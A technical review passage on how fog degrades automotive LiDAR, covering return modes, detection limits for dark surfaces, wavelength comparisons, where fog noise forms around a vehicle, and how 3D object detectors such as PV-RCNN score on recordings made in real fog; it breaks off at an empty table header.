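In theory, a sensor that reports the last return should do better in fog than one that reports the strongest. Bijelic and colleagues checked this by dividing the street scene into 122 slices, each 25 centimetres deep, and counting the points in each. The strongest and last returns gave the same counts in clear air, but in fog the last returns stayed closer to the clear-air counts. With the white board, the choice of return made almost no difference to the range, probably because the wet board reflected so strongly that its return was both the strongest and the last.

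The HDL-64S3D also lets users set the laser power and the noise threshold, the signal level below which the sensor ignores a peak. Bijelic and colleagues tested seven power levels with seven thresholds each as the fog density changed. More power produced more points and a longer range in dense fog, but high power overloaded the detector in light fog and clear air.

A threshold high enough to remove the noise also removes many real points, because backscatter from fog close to the sensor is strong and the return from a distant object is weak. Bijelic and colleagues concluded that the threshold needs to vary with distance. They put the total gain from multiple returns and adaptive thresholds at a few metres.

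In fog, the sensor's automatic power control ran at an average level of 5 out of 7, leaving some of the available power unused. Bijelic and colleagues suspect that the control stops raising the power as soon as the sensor receives any point at all, and fog close to the lens nearly always produces one. They also noticed that a board disappeared before its intensity had fallen to the lowest noise level, which suggests that weak light was not the only reason.

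### Dark surfaces disappear first

Li and colleagues looked for the lowest visibility at which a sensor still reports a given target's distance correctly, within a small tolerance. They call this the "disappear visibility". A lower value means the sensor can measure the target in denser fog. Researchers can use it to compare sensors, or to find which objects a single sensor stops measuring correctly first as fog thickens.

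The tests used the Velodyne UltraPuck, set to record only the strongest return. The targets were three boards with reflectivities of 5%, 50% and 90%, a pedestrian dummy, a car and two traffic signs, placed 5 to 27 metres away. Each run began in fog with a visibility of 10 metres. As the fog cleared, the researchers compared the distance measured by each laser beam, averaged over one second, with its measurement before the fog.

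One beam pointed at the 5% board from 15 metres away. In the densest fog, the sensor reported distances far shorter than 15 metres. The reported distance grew as the fog thinned and reached the true value at a visibility of 77 metres.

Attenuation alone does not explain a figure as high as 77 metres. Fog with that visibility lets through 31% of the light on the 30-metre round trip. The UltraPuck's specified range is 200 metres for a surface with 80% reflectivity, which implies about 50 metres for one with 5%. At 15 metres, the board's return should therefore have been about 11 times the detection threshold in clear air and still more than 3 times the threshold in this fog. By this estimate, attenuation would have hidden the board only when visibility fell below about 37 metres.

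The false short distances suggest the other mechanism, in which the fog's peak becomes stronger than the object's. Assuming a blind zone of 2 to 10 metres and a visibility of 77 metres, the pulse model predicts that this happens at about 16 metres for a 5% reflective surface. That is close to the board's distance, but the UltraPuck's real blind zone is unknown, so the agreement may be partly luck. If this explanation is right, a sensor in last-return mode could have kept detecting the board in much denser fog.

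Li and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to 565 of their 3,853 measurements to predict the disappear visibility for any distance and reflectivity. Reflectivity here is the sensor's own reading on its scale from 0 to 255.

| Distance | Very dark surface (reflectivity 1) | Retroreflector (reflectivity 120) | Strongest retroreflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 80 m | 13 m | 10 m |
| 15 m | 99 m | 19 m | 11 m |
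| 20 m | 103 m | 28 m | 12 m |
| 25 m | 135 m | 35 m | 14 m |

The values for retroreflectors are reliable, with average errors of about 4 metres or less, but those for dark surfaces are less so. For reflectivities below 10, the average error was 6 metres at distances of 10 to 15 metres and 22 metres at distances of 20 to 25 metres. The values in the right-hand column are also close to the lowest visibility tested, since no run started below 10 metres.

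Ordinary objects can be placed in this table by their readings on the sensor's scale, taken here at a distance of 15 metres. The 5% board measured 2.8 and the lower half of the pedestrian dummy measured 2.7, so the dummy's legs were about as dark to the laser as the board. Its upper half measured 18. In recordings at the same distance, the legs and the board barely appeared when visibility was 40 metres and appeared in full when it was 80 metres. The traffic signs measured 170 and 209, and the sensor detected them in full when visibility was only 15 metres.

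LiDAR would therefore detect a pedestrian in clothes as dark as the dummy's legs at the same distance as a road sign only if the fog were about five times thinner. Clothing colour is only a rough guide to detectability, because some black fabrics reflect near-infrared light quite well.

Fog hides some parts of a car from LiDAR before others. As the fog cleared, the number plate, with a score of 133, appeared first, followed by the bodywork at 16. The tyres and windows scored about 1 and were still not visible when the rest of the car was. The order also depends on the paint. *Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather* (2025) gives reflectivities from about 80% for white cars to 4% for black ones. The bodywork of a black car is therefore about as hard to detect as the 5% board, and in dense fog a LiDAR may receive few returns from the car except those from the plate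 and the reflectors in the lights.

### Measured comparisons of wavelengths

Kutila and colleagues tested whether light at 1,550 nanometres gets through fog better than light at 905 nanometres. They built a simple 1,550-nanometre LiDAR and placed it next to a 905-nanometre Ibeo Lux in the Cerema chamber. The two had the same type of detector, pulse length and beam width, but their pulse energies differed by a factor of about 1,000, far more than the twentyfold power advantage the researchers cite for the longer wavelength.

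They therefore compared each sensor only with itself, dividing the area under the target's peak at visibilities from 10 to 50 metres by the area at 50 metres. As the fog thickened, this ratio fell similarly for both sensors, in both large and small droplets. The 50-metre reference was also measured in fog, and the researchers accept that the sensors probably still differed in ways besides wavelength. Their result nevertheless agrees with Cerema's lamp measurements, which did not use LiDAR. The 1,550-nanometre sensor's greater power did make its signal stand out more clearly from the noise.

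Sensors using the longer wavelength may perform worse on wet targets because water absorbs that wavelength more strongly. Heinzler and colleagues cite calculations by Wojtanowski and colleagues in which 905-nanometre sensors perform better overall when fog, rain and wet surfaces are all included and differences in power are ignored.

*Impact of Fog Particles on 1.55 μm Automotive LiDAR Sensor Performance* (Zhan and Northrop, 2021), from the University of Minnesota, reports a much more favourable result for 1,550 nanometres. The sensor could still measure a target at visibilities below 6 metres. According to the project's final report, *Can Automated Vehicles "See" in Minnesota?* (Northrop, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), the target was only about 5 metres from the sensor and was covered in aluminium. The researchers filled the chamber with four five-second bursts from a fog machine, waited 20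 minutes for the fog to mix, and then let it out over an hour and a half. At the lowest visibility reading, 3.3 metres, the measured distance was 2 centimetres too long.

The sensor's reflectance readings suggest that this fog was unlike the fog at Cerema. Northrop and colleagues compared attenuation calculated from these readings with attenuation recorded by a visibility meter. The correlation was 0.98, but the fitted slope was only 0.026, so the LiDAR's signal weakened at about a fortieth of the rate that the visibility meter implied. At a visibility of 6 metres, less than 1% of the light should survive a 10-metre round trip, yet the fitted line implies a loss of only a few per cent.

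Very fine droplets could account for part of this gap, since particles smaller than the wavelength dim visible light far more than light at 1,550 nanometres. The sensor may also adjust its readings internally, and the chamber's walls affected the visibility meter. The experiment shows that fog barely distorts the measured distance as long as the sensor still detects the object's return, but it is weak evidence that a 1,550-nanometre sensor would detect a pedestrian through natural fog of the same visibility.

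### Newer sensor designs

Most of the sensors in these tests have spinning parts and date from the 2010s. Montalban and colleagues put a wider range into the Cerema chamber:

| Sensor | Wavelength | How it scans | Returns per pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-32 | 905 nm | spinning head | 2 |
| Ouster OS1-128 | 850 nm | spinning head | 1 |
| Livox Horizon | 905 nm | rotating prisms | 2 |
| Cepton 860 | 905 nm | vibrating optical module | 1 |
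| AEye 4SightM | 1,550 nm | tiny moving mirror | 4 |

The targets stood up to 23 metres away and included boards with reflectivities from 10% to 90%. The sensors responded differently to the same conditions, but these differences are hard to trace to a cause because each product has its own wavelength, laser power, detector, scan pattern and number of returns. A still scene can also favour a particular design. The Livox sensor shifts its scan pattern between frames, so it gradually covers the whole view if nothing moves. This advantage shrinks in traffic. The front windows of all five sensors were protected from water, so the results exclude the effect of droplets that may collect there on a real vehicle.

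Frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) LiDAR sends out a continuous beam whose frequency changes steadily, and mixes the returning light with a copy of the outgoing beam. The difference in frequency gives the distance to a surface and how fast the surface is approaching or receding. *AevaScenes* (2026), a driving dataset recorded with sensors from the FMCW manufacturer Aeva, says this type of LiDAR has "minimal degradation in fog" because the mixing rejects light that does not match the copy.

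That argument works well for sunlight and other vehicles' lasers but less well for fog, because the droplets send back the sensor's own light, and the light they scatter out of the beam is lost to any receiver. FMCW sensors may still separate an object from the backscatter better than pulsed ones do. In *FMCW vs. Time-of-Flight LiDAR*, the manufacturer Innoviz, which sells only pulsed LiDAR, reports that it spent several years building FMCW prototypes and testing them in conditions that included fog, and concluded instead that pulsed sensors were the better choice for cars. Both companies have a commercial interest in the comparison, so a test of the two types on the same boards at the same measured visibility would be far more informative than either claim.

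Few laboratories have a chamber large enough for such a test. *A simple experimental method to estimate and benchmark automotive LIDARs performance* proposes a cheaper alternative, in which all the fog is held in a transparent box with 1-metre sides between the sensor and the targets. The targets stay dry and can be at any distance. But the fog in the box would need a visibility of under 2 metres to weaken a return as much as 30 metres of fog with a visibility of 50 metres. All its backscatter would then come from one place, and a sensor may handle that quite differently from fog that begins at the lens. The box is therefore better suited to ranking sensors than to predicting their range on a road.

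### Full waveforms in machine-made fog

When a LiDAR sensor misses an object in fog, the object may have left no trace in the returning light, or the electronics may have discarded its peak. Telling which happened requires the full waveform of the returning light, which sensors that output only finished points do not provide. Ikeda and colleagues recorded the full waveform of every ray in 7,527 foggy frames, and they plan to release the dataset after their paper is accepted. The only earlier collection of real full waveforms in fog, made by Scheuble and colleagues in 2025, had 13 frames.

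The researchers took the measurements in an outdoor car park, with one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from the sensor. A stage fog machine blew fog into the space between. The sensor counts single photons in steps of 1 nanosecond, each equivalent to 15 centimetres of distance. Before each fog release, the researchers added up about 100 clear frames of the scene to find where each ray met a solid surface. They could then look for a peak, however weak, within 30 centimetres of that position in the foggy waveform.

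They graded the 58 recorded sequences by how much of the vehicles' clear-air peak height remained in fog, and counted how often the object's peak was among the strongest on its ray:

| Class | Peak height remaining | Frames | Object among the two strongest peaks | Object among the three strongest peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% or more | 4,007 | 79.7% | 87.1% |
| Moderate | 40% to 70% | 2,451 | 53.4% | 65.8% |
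| Hard | under 40% | 1,069 | 25.5% | 34.9% |

A sensor that reports only the strongest return would have detected the object on 26.4% of the rays in the moderate class and 11.6% in the hard class. The moderate figure is more surprising because the vehicles in that class kept around half of their clear-air signal. Most of their points were lost because other peaks were higher than the vehicle's, much as the 5% board in the Cerema chamber disappeared while fog still let through almost a third of its light. Recording a second and a third return helps considerably, but the sensor still misses the object on about two thirds of the rays in the hard class. Some of the missing information remains in the waveform, and several groups are working on ways to recover it.

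Fog may not have caused every missing peak. Even in clear air, a ray may fail to return a strong peak from a window or polished paint, but Ikeda and colleagues give no matching clear-air figures. Such surfaces could account for some of the 12.9% of rays that lost the object even in the easy class. The steep fall from the easy class to the hard one is harder to explain without fog.

These classes are difficult to convert into visibilities. In uniform fog, a car 15 metres away would lose 60% of its return at a visibility of about 100 metres, so the hard class starts at a level of attenuation that drivers do meet. But the fog in the car park was a drifting bank, and much of its backscatter came from well in front of the sensor. Stage machines also tend to produce finer droplets than natural fog, often from a mixture of water and glycol, and these can scatter back a different share of the light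 for the same attenuation.

However, the short distances probably make the percentages too optimistic for traffic. Moving a car from 20 metres to 40 would cut its return to a quarter even in clear air, while the peak from a fog bank near the sensor would stay the same height. The fog would therefore hide the car on a larger share of rays, and fewer rays would reach the car to begin with.

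## Where fog noise appears around a vehicle

Fog noise points seldom surround a vehicle evenly, even when the fog is equally dense on all sides. Hahner and colleagues show a scan that a Velodyne HDL-64E recorded on a foggy road with a hill on the left and a guardrail on the right, with open space behind the guardrail. After the researchers removed the ground returns, fog noise points filled the right side of the scan, but there were none on the left.

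Where fog noise appears depends on what each beam hits behind the fog. In strongest-return mode, a sensor reports a surface if it is closer than the crossover distance. If the surface is farther away or there is none, the sensor reports fog. In the pulse model, at a visibility of 50 metres, the crossover distance for an ordinary surface facing the sensor is 9 to 18 metres, depending on the sensor's blind zone.

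This rule predicts the noise for each beam. Suppose the sensor is 1.8 metres above the road, the hillside is 7 metres to the left, the guardrail is 5 metres to the right, and the nearest trees beyond it are 60 metres away. These distances are illustrative, not measured in the real scene.

| Beam | First surface on its path | What the sensor reports |
|---|---|---|
| Left, level | Hillside at 7 m | Hillside |
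| Right, 15° down | Guardrail at 5 m | Guardrail |
| Right, level | Trees at 60 m | Fog |
| Ahead, 20° down | Road at 5 m | Road |
| Ahead, 3° down | Road at 34 m | Fog |
| Ahead, 5° up | None | Fog |

The level beams to the left and right cross the same fog near the car and produce the same amount of backscatter. The return from the hillside has a higher peak than the return from the fog, while the return from the trees has a lower one.

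Reporting the last return instead of the strongest removes only part of this noise. In another foggy scene, from an existing dataset, Hahner and colleagues found less noise in the last returns than in the strongest, but still a significant amount. A beam aimed at the trees may produce a weak second peak, which a sensor in last-return mode can report, but a beam aimed at the sky produces no second peak, so the fog's return is both the strongest and the last.

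### Rings and half rings in a driving simulator

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases*, added the fog equations to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. (SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, concerns hazards that arise without a vehicle fault.) They set visibility to 50 metres and placed a car in three surroundings.

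In the middle of an open junction, the noise formed a ring around the car. Level beams travelled a long way in every direction before they reached an object, so the fog produced a higher peak in the returned signal than the objects did. The distance of the fog's peak depends on the sensor and the fog density but not on the compass direction, so the noise points lay at a similar distance all around the car. In a separate series at the junction, the noise grew more intense when visibility fell from 50 metres to 20.

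With buildings close to the car's right side, the noise disappeared there and left a half ring on the other side. A wall can also clear less than half of the ring. In the pulse model, a long wall 8 metres to the right that reflects 20% of the light clears a sector of roughly 50 to 120 degrees, depending on the blind zone. A beam at right angles to the wall travels 8 metres, but one at 60 degrees to that direction travels 16 and strikes the wall at a slant. A surface that scatters light evenly sends less back to the sensor from that angle. A nearer or brighter wall would clear more.

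Dark objects can leave gaps in the cleared sector because their crossover distance is shorter. If a black car and a road sign both stand 15 metres away in this fog, the sensor may report fog in the direction of the car and still report the sign. Large windows and polished paint can have the same effect. Li, He and colleagues take each surface's reflectivity from the simulated scene, so their simulator can reproduce these gaps. The simulation by Hahner and colleagues cannot reproduce them because it uses one fixed reflectivity for every surface.

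On a slope, the noise gathered directly in front of the climbing car. Li, He and colleagues attribute this to the car's upward tilt, which sends many of the forward beams into the air, while most of the backward beams hit the ground. However, the pattern changes only where the gradient changes nearby. On a long, even slope, the road tilts by the same angle as the car, so every beam reaches the road at the same distance as on level ground.

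Suppose a car is climbing a road that rises 1 metre in every 10 and levels off 5 metres ahead of the sensor. A beam that points 10 degrees down relative to the car's floor would meet an unbroken slope after about 10 metres. Here it passes over the crest and meets the level road after about 17 metres, where the fog's peak is higher than the road's. If the slope instead begins 5 metres behind the car, a rear beam that points 6 degrees down meets the level road after 11 metres rather than 17, and with the longer blind zone the sensor reports the road instead of fog. A car near a crest should therefore have more noise ahead, and a car near the foot of a hill should have less noise behind. A car that has just started downhill should have the extra noise behind it, where the crest is. This fits the researchers' remark that noise forms on the uphill side whether a car is climbing or descending.

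Openings in nearby surfaces have the same effect as open ground. In one driving test, noise gathered at a tunnel entrance, where the beams had a long clear path inside, and the car stopped.

### The height of the noise

The height of a fog noise point follows from the sensor's height h, the distance r to the fog's peak and the angle θ at which the beam rises:

height = h + r sin θ

If the sensor is 1.8 metres above the road and the fog peak is 5 metres away, the point appears 1.8 metres above the road on a level beam and 3.1 metres above it on a beam that rises 15 degrees.

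The road limits how low the noise can lie, because beams that point steeply downwards hit the road before the crossover distance. That distance is shorter for a road than for a wall because the beams strike the road at a shallow angle and little light comes back. Allowing for the angle, the pulse model gives a crossover distance of 6 to 11 metres for a road that reflects 20% of the light. At 11 metres, the sensor detects the road with beams that point more than about 9 degrees downwards. The lowest noise is then about 1 metre above the ground, roughly level with a car's bonnet.

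Li, He and colleagues report that the noise typically lies 4.5 to 4.7 metres above the ground, which they describe as the height of taller vehicles such as fire engines and SUVs. That range is hard to reconcile with ordinary vehicles and sensors. SUVs are usually less than 2 metres tall, and few fire engines exceed 4 metres. A beam from a sensor at 1.8 metres would have to rise about 33 degrees to place a point at 4.5 metres if the fog's peak were 5 metres away, or about 16 degrees if it were 10 metres away. The range probably reflects the position and beam angles of the simulated sensor, so it does not carry over to other vehicles.

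Beams that point at the sky produce no points in clear air, so any fog return from them adds a point rather than replacing a real one. Hahner and colleagues' method cannot create these extra points because it only alters points already in a clear-weather scan. A simulator such as CARLA, which traces every beam, can include them.

### Measured noise in real fog

The simulated rings illustrate the rule but are not independent evidence for it, because Li, He and colleagues took their equations from Hahner and colleagues, and those equations place noise in open directions by design. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* uses the same equations, so its false points near the sensor do not confirm the rule either.

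Hahner and colleagues made a more useful check by comparing the equations with a real scan, although only by eye and for one scene. They took a clear recording whose layout resembled the guardrail scene, added simulated fog with a visibility of 50 metres and obtained a similar half circle of noise. The spread of the simulated points is also partly artificial, because the researchers multiply each fog point's distance by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. Without this adjustment, the points would all lie exactly on a circle.

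An earlier simulation by Bijelic and colleagues did not produce the half circle. Hahner and colleagues found that in a second scene, with open space on the right and vegetation on the left, the simulation created visible fog returns only at visibilities below 25 metres, which does not match real measurements. Bijelic and colleagues had designed it to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre fog chamber, where walls surround the sensor.

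Chamber recordings show what happens when every beam ends at a surface. For *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019), Heinzler, Piewak and colleagues recorded four street scenes in the Cerema chamber at visibilities of 10 to 100 metres. They first scanned each scene in clear air. They then labelled a point in the foggy scan as real if it lay within 35 centimetres of a distance that the same beam had measured in clear air, and as fog otherwise. When they tested this method on clear recordings alone, it mislabelled about 0.4% of the points.

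As the fog thickened, fog points replaced surface points one for one, so the total number of points stayed the same as in clear air. This agrees with the rule, but a chamber cannot test the rule fully because no beam in it points at open sky.

Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022) tested open beams directly in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*. They recorded natural weather for six months with three LiDARs at an airfield in Darmstadt, Germany, and measured visibility with a separate instrument. A roof over the sensors kept most of the water off their covers. The researchers counted returns within 30 metres from upward-pointing beams, which produced none in clear air.

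The three sensors differed widely in how readily they registered fog. The Blickfeld Cube 1 began to register it when visibility fell below 2,500 metres, which is still too clear to count as fog under the international definition. The Ouster OS1-32 began at 800 metres. The Velodyne VLP-16 registered almost no fog points at any visibility during the six months.

An open beam therefore produces noise only if the fog's peak exceeds the sensor's detection threshold and the sensor's software does not discard it. The Velodyne result may not hold in denser fog. Heinzler and colleagues tested the same model in the Cerema chamber at visibilities of 20 to 60 metres and describe its behaviour as comparable to that of a Valeo Scala, which recorded many fog returns at short distances.

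More recently, Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, recorded heavy fog from a car on a test track in South Korea. The car carried two Velodyne VLP-32C sensors at a height of 1.5 metres, and a neural network labelled the fog points. Fog points were dense between 0.5 and 3 metres from the sensors, and beyond that, points from objects in the scene began to dominate. Given the sensor height, a fog point within 3 metres could be no higher than 4.5 metres.

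The distance of the noise varies widely between sensors:

| Measurement | Sensor | Where the noise lay |
|---|---|---|
| Linnhoff and colleagues, natural fog | Blickfeld Cube 1 | 95% of first returns between 3 m and an outer limit of 6.5 to 10 m |
| Linnhoff and colleagues, natural fog | Ouster OS1-32 | 95% between 0.2 and 0.5 m, except in the densest fog |
| Lee, heavy fog on a test track | Velodyne VLP-32C | Dense between 0.5 and 3 m |
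| Heinzler and colleagues, chamber at 20 to 40 m visibility | Valeo Scala | Nearly all first returns within 5 m |

The Blickfeld discards everything closer than 3 metres, so none of its noise appeared nearer than that. Its noise moved closer as the fog thickened, as the pulse model predicts, because denser fog weakens the backscatter from fog farther away. The Ouster's noise was so close to the sensor that it would usually fall above the roof of the car carrying it, where software can safely delete it, but the Blickfeld's noise appeared at distances where there may be other road users.

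None of these studies breaks down the noise by what stood behind it. Linnhoff and colleagues counted only beams into open air, and Lee gives no breakdown by direction. Heinzler and colleagues restricted their point cloud analysis to a strip 3 metres wide and 20 metres long in front of the car, partly because guardrails and roadside vegetation would otherwise have affected the results. *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* compared a real sensor with a simulated one and found that false detections increased on both as visibility fell, and that the mismatch between them grew in dense fog. The comparison covers only the amount of noise, not its direction.

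A direct test would group the beams by their clear-air distance and count the fog points in each group. The recordings by Heinzler, Piewak and colleagues already contain each beam's clear-air distance and whether it produced a fog point. If the rule is right, the share of fog points should rise with the distance to the surface, and rise sooner for dark surfaces than for bright ones. Until someone does this outdoors, the evidence for the full pattern is a few road scenes and a well-founded model.

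### When the fog is patchy

In patchy fog, noise can appear well away from the sensor and in front of objects that would be visible in uniform fog. *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* (2025) describes how noise from dense fog or dust often forms a wall at the cloud's boundary, whereas noise from snow is scattered and thins with distance. Heinzler and colleagues also compare fog with dust, citing experiments in which a LiDAR measured the front edge of a dust cloud once the cloud let through less than about 70% of the light.

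In the earlier example of a car 30 metres away behind a dense fog bank, the return from the bank has a peak nearly four times as high as the return from a normal surface on the car, according to the pulse model. The sensor would therefore report points near the front of the bank instead of on the car, and no points close to the sensor. Beams that pass beside the bank would reach the background as if there were no fog, so the noise would appear only in the directions the bank occupies and would move as the bank drifted.

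The car-park recordings by Ikeda and colleagues contain such fog banks. The fog weakened neighbouring beams by different amounts and hid some parts of a vehicle but not others. Labels mark the fog's returns along each beam, so the recordings could show where noise forms in a drifting bank. But the sensor covered only 40 degrees horizontally, so the recordings cannot show the pattern all around a car.

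Shallow fog should also change the pattern. Radiation fog can begin as a layer lower than a car's roof. If the layer were 1 metre deep and the sensor sat at 1.8 metres, level and upward beams would meet no fog. A beam pointing 5 degrees down would enter the layer about 9 metres away, so any noise would begin there and lie close to the road.

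## Detectors tested on recordings made in real fog

A 3D object detector receives only the point cloud. In fog, some points are missing and others are false, and nothing in the data marks which. The resulting errors depend mainly on how many real points remain on an object and where the false points lie.

### From a damaged point cloud to a wrong box

If a LiDAR's beams are 0.18 degrees apart horizontally and 0.35 degrees vertically, the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high receives about 350 points at 20 metres and about 90 at 40 metres. In the hardest car-park recordings by Ikeda and colleagues, the car produced the strongest return on only 11.6% of the rays aimed at it. At that rate, a sensor that reports only the strongest return would keep about 40 points on the nearer car and 10 on the farther one. The loss at 40 metres would be greater than this, because the light crosses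 more fog.

In PV-RCNN, these few points fill few voxels, so the overhead map holds only a faint pattern at the car's position. The template boxes there get low scores, and the best of them may not be among the 100 proposals that the network keeps. If one is, the second stage has little data for refining it, because few of the 2,048 keypoints can lie on the car. A network trained on clear weather has also had few training examples of cars 20 metres away with so few points. The box therefore gets a low confidence score, and the vehicle's software discards it and misses the car, even though the sensor reported some points on it. Better training cannot help where no points remain. In the simulated dense fog of *FogDrive*, few points survived beyond about 36 metres, which limited the detectors' scores however much foggy data they had trained on.

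Fog noise can also make a detector propose a box where there is no object. Batten and Lomuscio (2025), in *Improving Weather-based OOD Generalisation in Lidar-based Object Detection Models via Adversarial Training*, describe how this could happen in PointRCNN, whose first stage labels every point as foreground or background and proposes a box for each foreground point. If the network mistakes a single fog noise point for part of a car, it proposes a box there. The second stage refines and scores the proposals, and usually gives a low score to one based on a lone point. A dense patch of noise is more dangerous because it can resemble a pedestrian or the visible corner of a car.

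False points near a real object can distort its bounding box. PV-RCNN refines each proposal partly with keypoints outside it, so noise just in front of a car can pull the box forwards or stretch it. Missing points have a similar effect. If only the points on the rear bumper remain, the network has to infer where the front of the car is.

A misplaced box still counts as a detection if its overlap with the true box, measured as intersection over union (IoU), meets the threshold. For a box of the right size on a car 4 metres long, an error of 0.7 metres along its length lowers the IoU to 0.7, and an error of 1.3 metres lowers it to 0.5. Much smaller errors matter for pedestrians. If a pedestrian's box is 60 centimetres deep, an error of 20 centimetres along that depth lowers the IoU to 0.5, and an error of 36 centimetres lowers it to 0.25.

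The vehicle's software also needs a confidence threshold. Raising it can remove phantoms, but it can also make the software miss more real objects. In the earlier example of four real cars and five reported boxes, the boxes with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 are correct, and those with 0.70 and 0.30 are phantoms.

| Confidence threshold | Phantoms | Missed cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 2 |
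| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 1 |

If fog lowered the confidence of the third correct box from 0.60 to 0.25, a threshold of 0.50 would miss that car too. A threshold low enough to recover it would also accept the phantom at 0.30.

Hahner and colleagues illustrate all these errors with three scenes recorded in natural dense fog. PV-RCNN, trained only on clear-weather data, detected objects that weren't there in one scene, missed real objects in another and placed its boxes inaccurately in the third. The researchers picked the scenes to show the benefit of a training method, so the scenes are not evidence of how common each error is.

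### The Seeing Through Fog dataset

The Seeing Through Fog dataset made it possible to score detectors in natural fog. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues recorded it for *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), driving 10,000 kilometres of roads in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. Their car carried cameras, a radar and two Velodyne LiDARs, an HDL-64 S3D and a VLP-32C. They collected 1.4 million frames and labelled every hundredth one, which is one every ten seconds.

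Only about 2,000 of the labelled frames contain fog, even though the winter drives were planned to find bad weather. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog occurs in 0.01% of typical driving in North America. They therefore intended the foggy frames for testing and trained their networks only on clear weather. The training and test recordings come from different places, so a detector cannot score better because it was trained on the same streets.

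Hahner and colleagues tested on 1,847 scenes in clear weather, 946 in light fog and 786 in dense fog. Annotators sorted the fog by eye, calling it light when visibility fell below 1 kilometre and dense when it fell below 100 metres. Both categories are broad. A car 30 metres away returns 84% of its clear-air signal when visibility is 1 kilometre but only 17% when visibility is 100 metres, and the light-fog set spans this whole range. A score for dense fog also combines results from visibilities just under 100 metres with results from much lower ones.

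*Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) tests on synthetic fog, on the grounds that real recordings usually lack visibility figures and are difficult to label reliably. Seeing Through Fog includes 1,500 labelled frames at known visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 metres, but these were recorded in a fog chamber, not on the road.

### Five detectors trained on clear weather

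In 2021, Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors on 3,469 clear-weather scenes from the dataset and tested them on all three sets. The table gives their AP at moderate difficulty, with an IoU threshold of 0.5 for cars and 0.25 for pedestrians.

| Detector | Cars, clear | Cars, light fog | Cars, dense fog | Pedestrians, dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.05 | 70.17 | 46.00 | 41.92 |
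| PointRCNN | 76.52 | 71.48 | 45.03 | 38.38 |
| SECOND | 75.20 | 70.07 | 42.99 | 35.37 |
| Part-A² | 73.79 | 65.88 | 38.15 | 39.29 |
| PointPillars | 74.64 | 68.47 | 35.23 | 25.35 |

The detectors scored 5 to 8 points lower on cars in light fog than in clear weather, and 31 to 39 points lower in dense fog. The gap between the best and worst detectors grew from about 3 points in clear weather to almost 11 in dense fog. PointPillars beat Part-A² in clear weather and light fog but fell behind it in dense fog, so clear-weather rankings are an unreliable guide to which detector will perform best in dense fog.

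PV-RCNN and PointRCNN, which did best on cars in dense fog, both use the exact positions of individual points. PointPillars, which did worst, groups points into vertical columns, so noise in mid-air shares a column with whatever stands below it. These differences may partly explain the ranking, but Hahner and colleagues did not test this, and SECOND did better on cars than Part-A² even though SECOND works only on voxels.

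The dense-fog set contains only 1,186 cars, so chance can shift a score in the table by a point or two. PV-RCNN's 1-point lead over PointRCNN could be due to chance, but its lead of almost 11 points over PointPillars is too large for that.

The pedestrian scores are close to the car scores only because the overlap threshold for pedestrians is looser. At the 0.5 threshold used for cars, PV-RCNN's pedestrian score in dense fog falls from 42 to 15 and PointPillars' from 25 to 10. Hahner and colleagues do not report clear-weather scores for pedestrians, so their results do not show how much of the difficulty is due to fog.

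Hahner and colleagues relaxed the thresholds because the standard ones gave very low scores, and they argue that in bad weather a rough detection is better than none. In their supplement, which reports the stricter results, PV-RCNN's AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.7 was 43 in clear weather, 38 in light fog and 22 in dense fog. Dense fog cut the score by about half, compared with 40% at the looser threshold, which suggests that fog makes the surviving boxes less accurate as well as fewer. Much of the inaccuracy is vertical. When the boxes are compared only from above, ignoring height, the strict score rises by about 62% in dense fog, from 22 to 36, and by about 44% in clear weather, from 43 to 62.

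In dense fog, KITTI's three difficulty levels no longer separate easy cars from hard ones. The levels grade objects by their height in the camera image, how much other objects hide them and how much of them the edge of the image cuts off. In clear weather, PV-RCNN scored 80 on easy cars, 77 on moderate and 71 on hard. In dense fog it scored 45, 46 and 45. The camera's resolution may be part of the reason. KITTI requires an easy object to be at least 40 pixels tall, and in these images a car 1.5 metres high is that tall at about 100 metres. If the researchers kept KITTI's limit, many "easy" cars were much too far away for a LiDAR to detect in dense fog.

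### Missed cars or phantom cars

An AP of 46 can result from very different failures. AP cannot exceed recall, so PV-RCNN must have found at least about 46% of the cars in dense fog. Out of 1,000 cars, a detector would score 46 if it found 460 and made no false detections, or if it found all 1,000 but also made about 1,170 false detections, spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. A vehicle using the first detector would risk driving into cars it had missed, while one using the second would keep braking for cars that weren't there.

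Missed cars probably account for most of the drop, because the labels leave out most of the places where fog creates noise. They cover only the view of a forward-facing camera, which spans about 40 degrees for the stereo cameras that Bijelic and colleagues used. Five metres ahead of the camera, this view is 3.6 metres wide. Fog noise tends to lie within a few metres of the sensor and often to the side, as in the scene with the guardrail, so many potential phantoms fall outside the labelled area. Hahner and colleagues expect their training method to show a larger benefit on data labelled in all directions, but they knew of no such public dataset in 2021.

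Researchers could count phantoms separately. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) does this for reflections in glass, another source of false points. It labels the ghost images of people that appear behind glass walls, runs PV-RCNN on the point clouds and counts how many ghosts the detector reports as pedestrians. A similar count for fog would need labels on the noise points, and the Seeing Through Fog scores do not use such labels.

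The dense-fog set has only 28 cyclists, too few for a meaningful comparison. Finding one more can change the AP by about 3.6 points. All five detectors scored between 23 and 26, so a single cyclist could account for the difference between any two of them.

The foggy scenes are also different scenes from the clear ones, with different traffic. Bijelic and colleagues warn that this can raise scores in bad weather, for example when fewer cars are on the road or when they keep larger gaps and hide each other less. Their own tests give a rough idea of the size of the effect. They trained the same type of image-based detector separately on each sensor's data, always in clear weather, and scored it on cars at moderate difficulty:

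| Input | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
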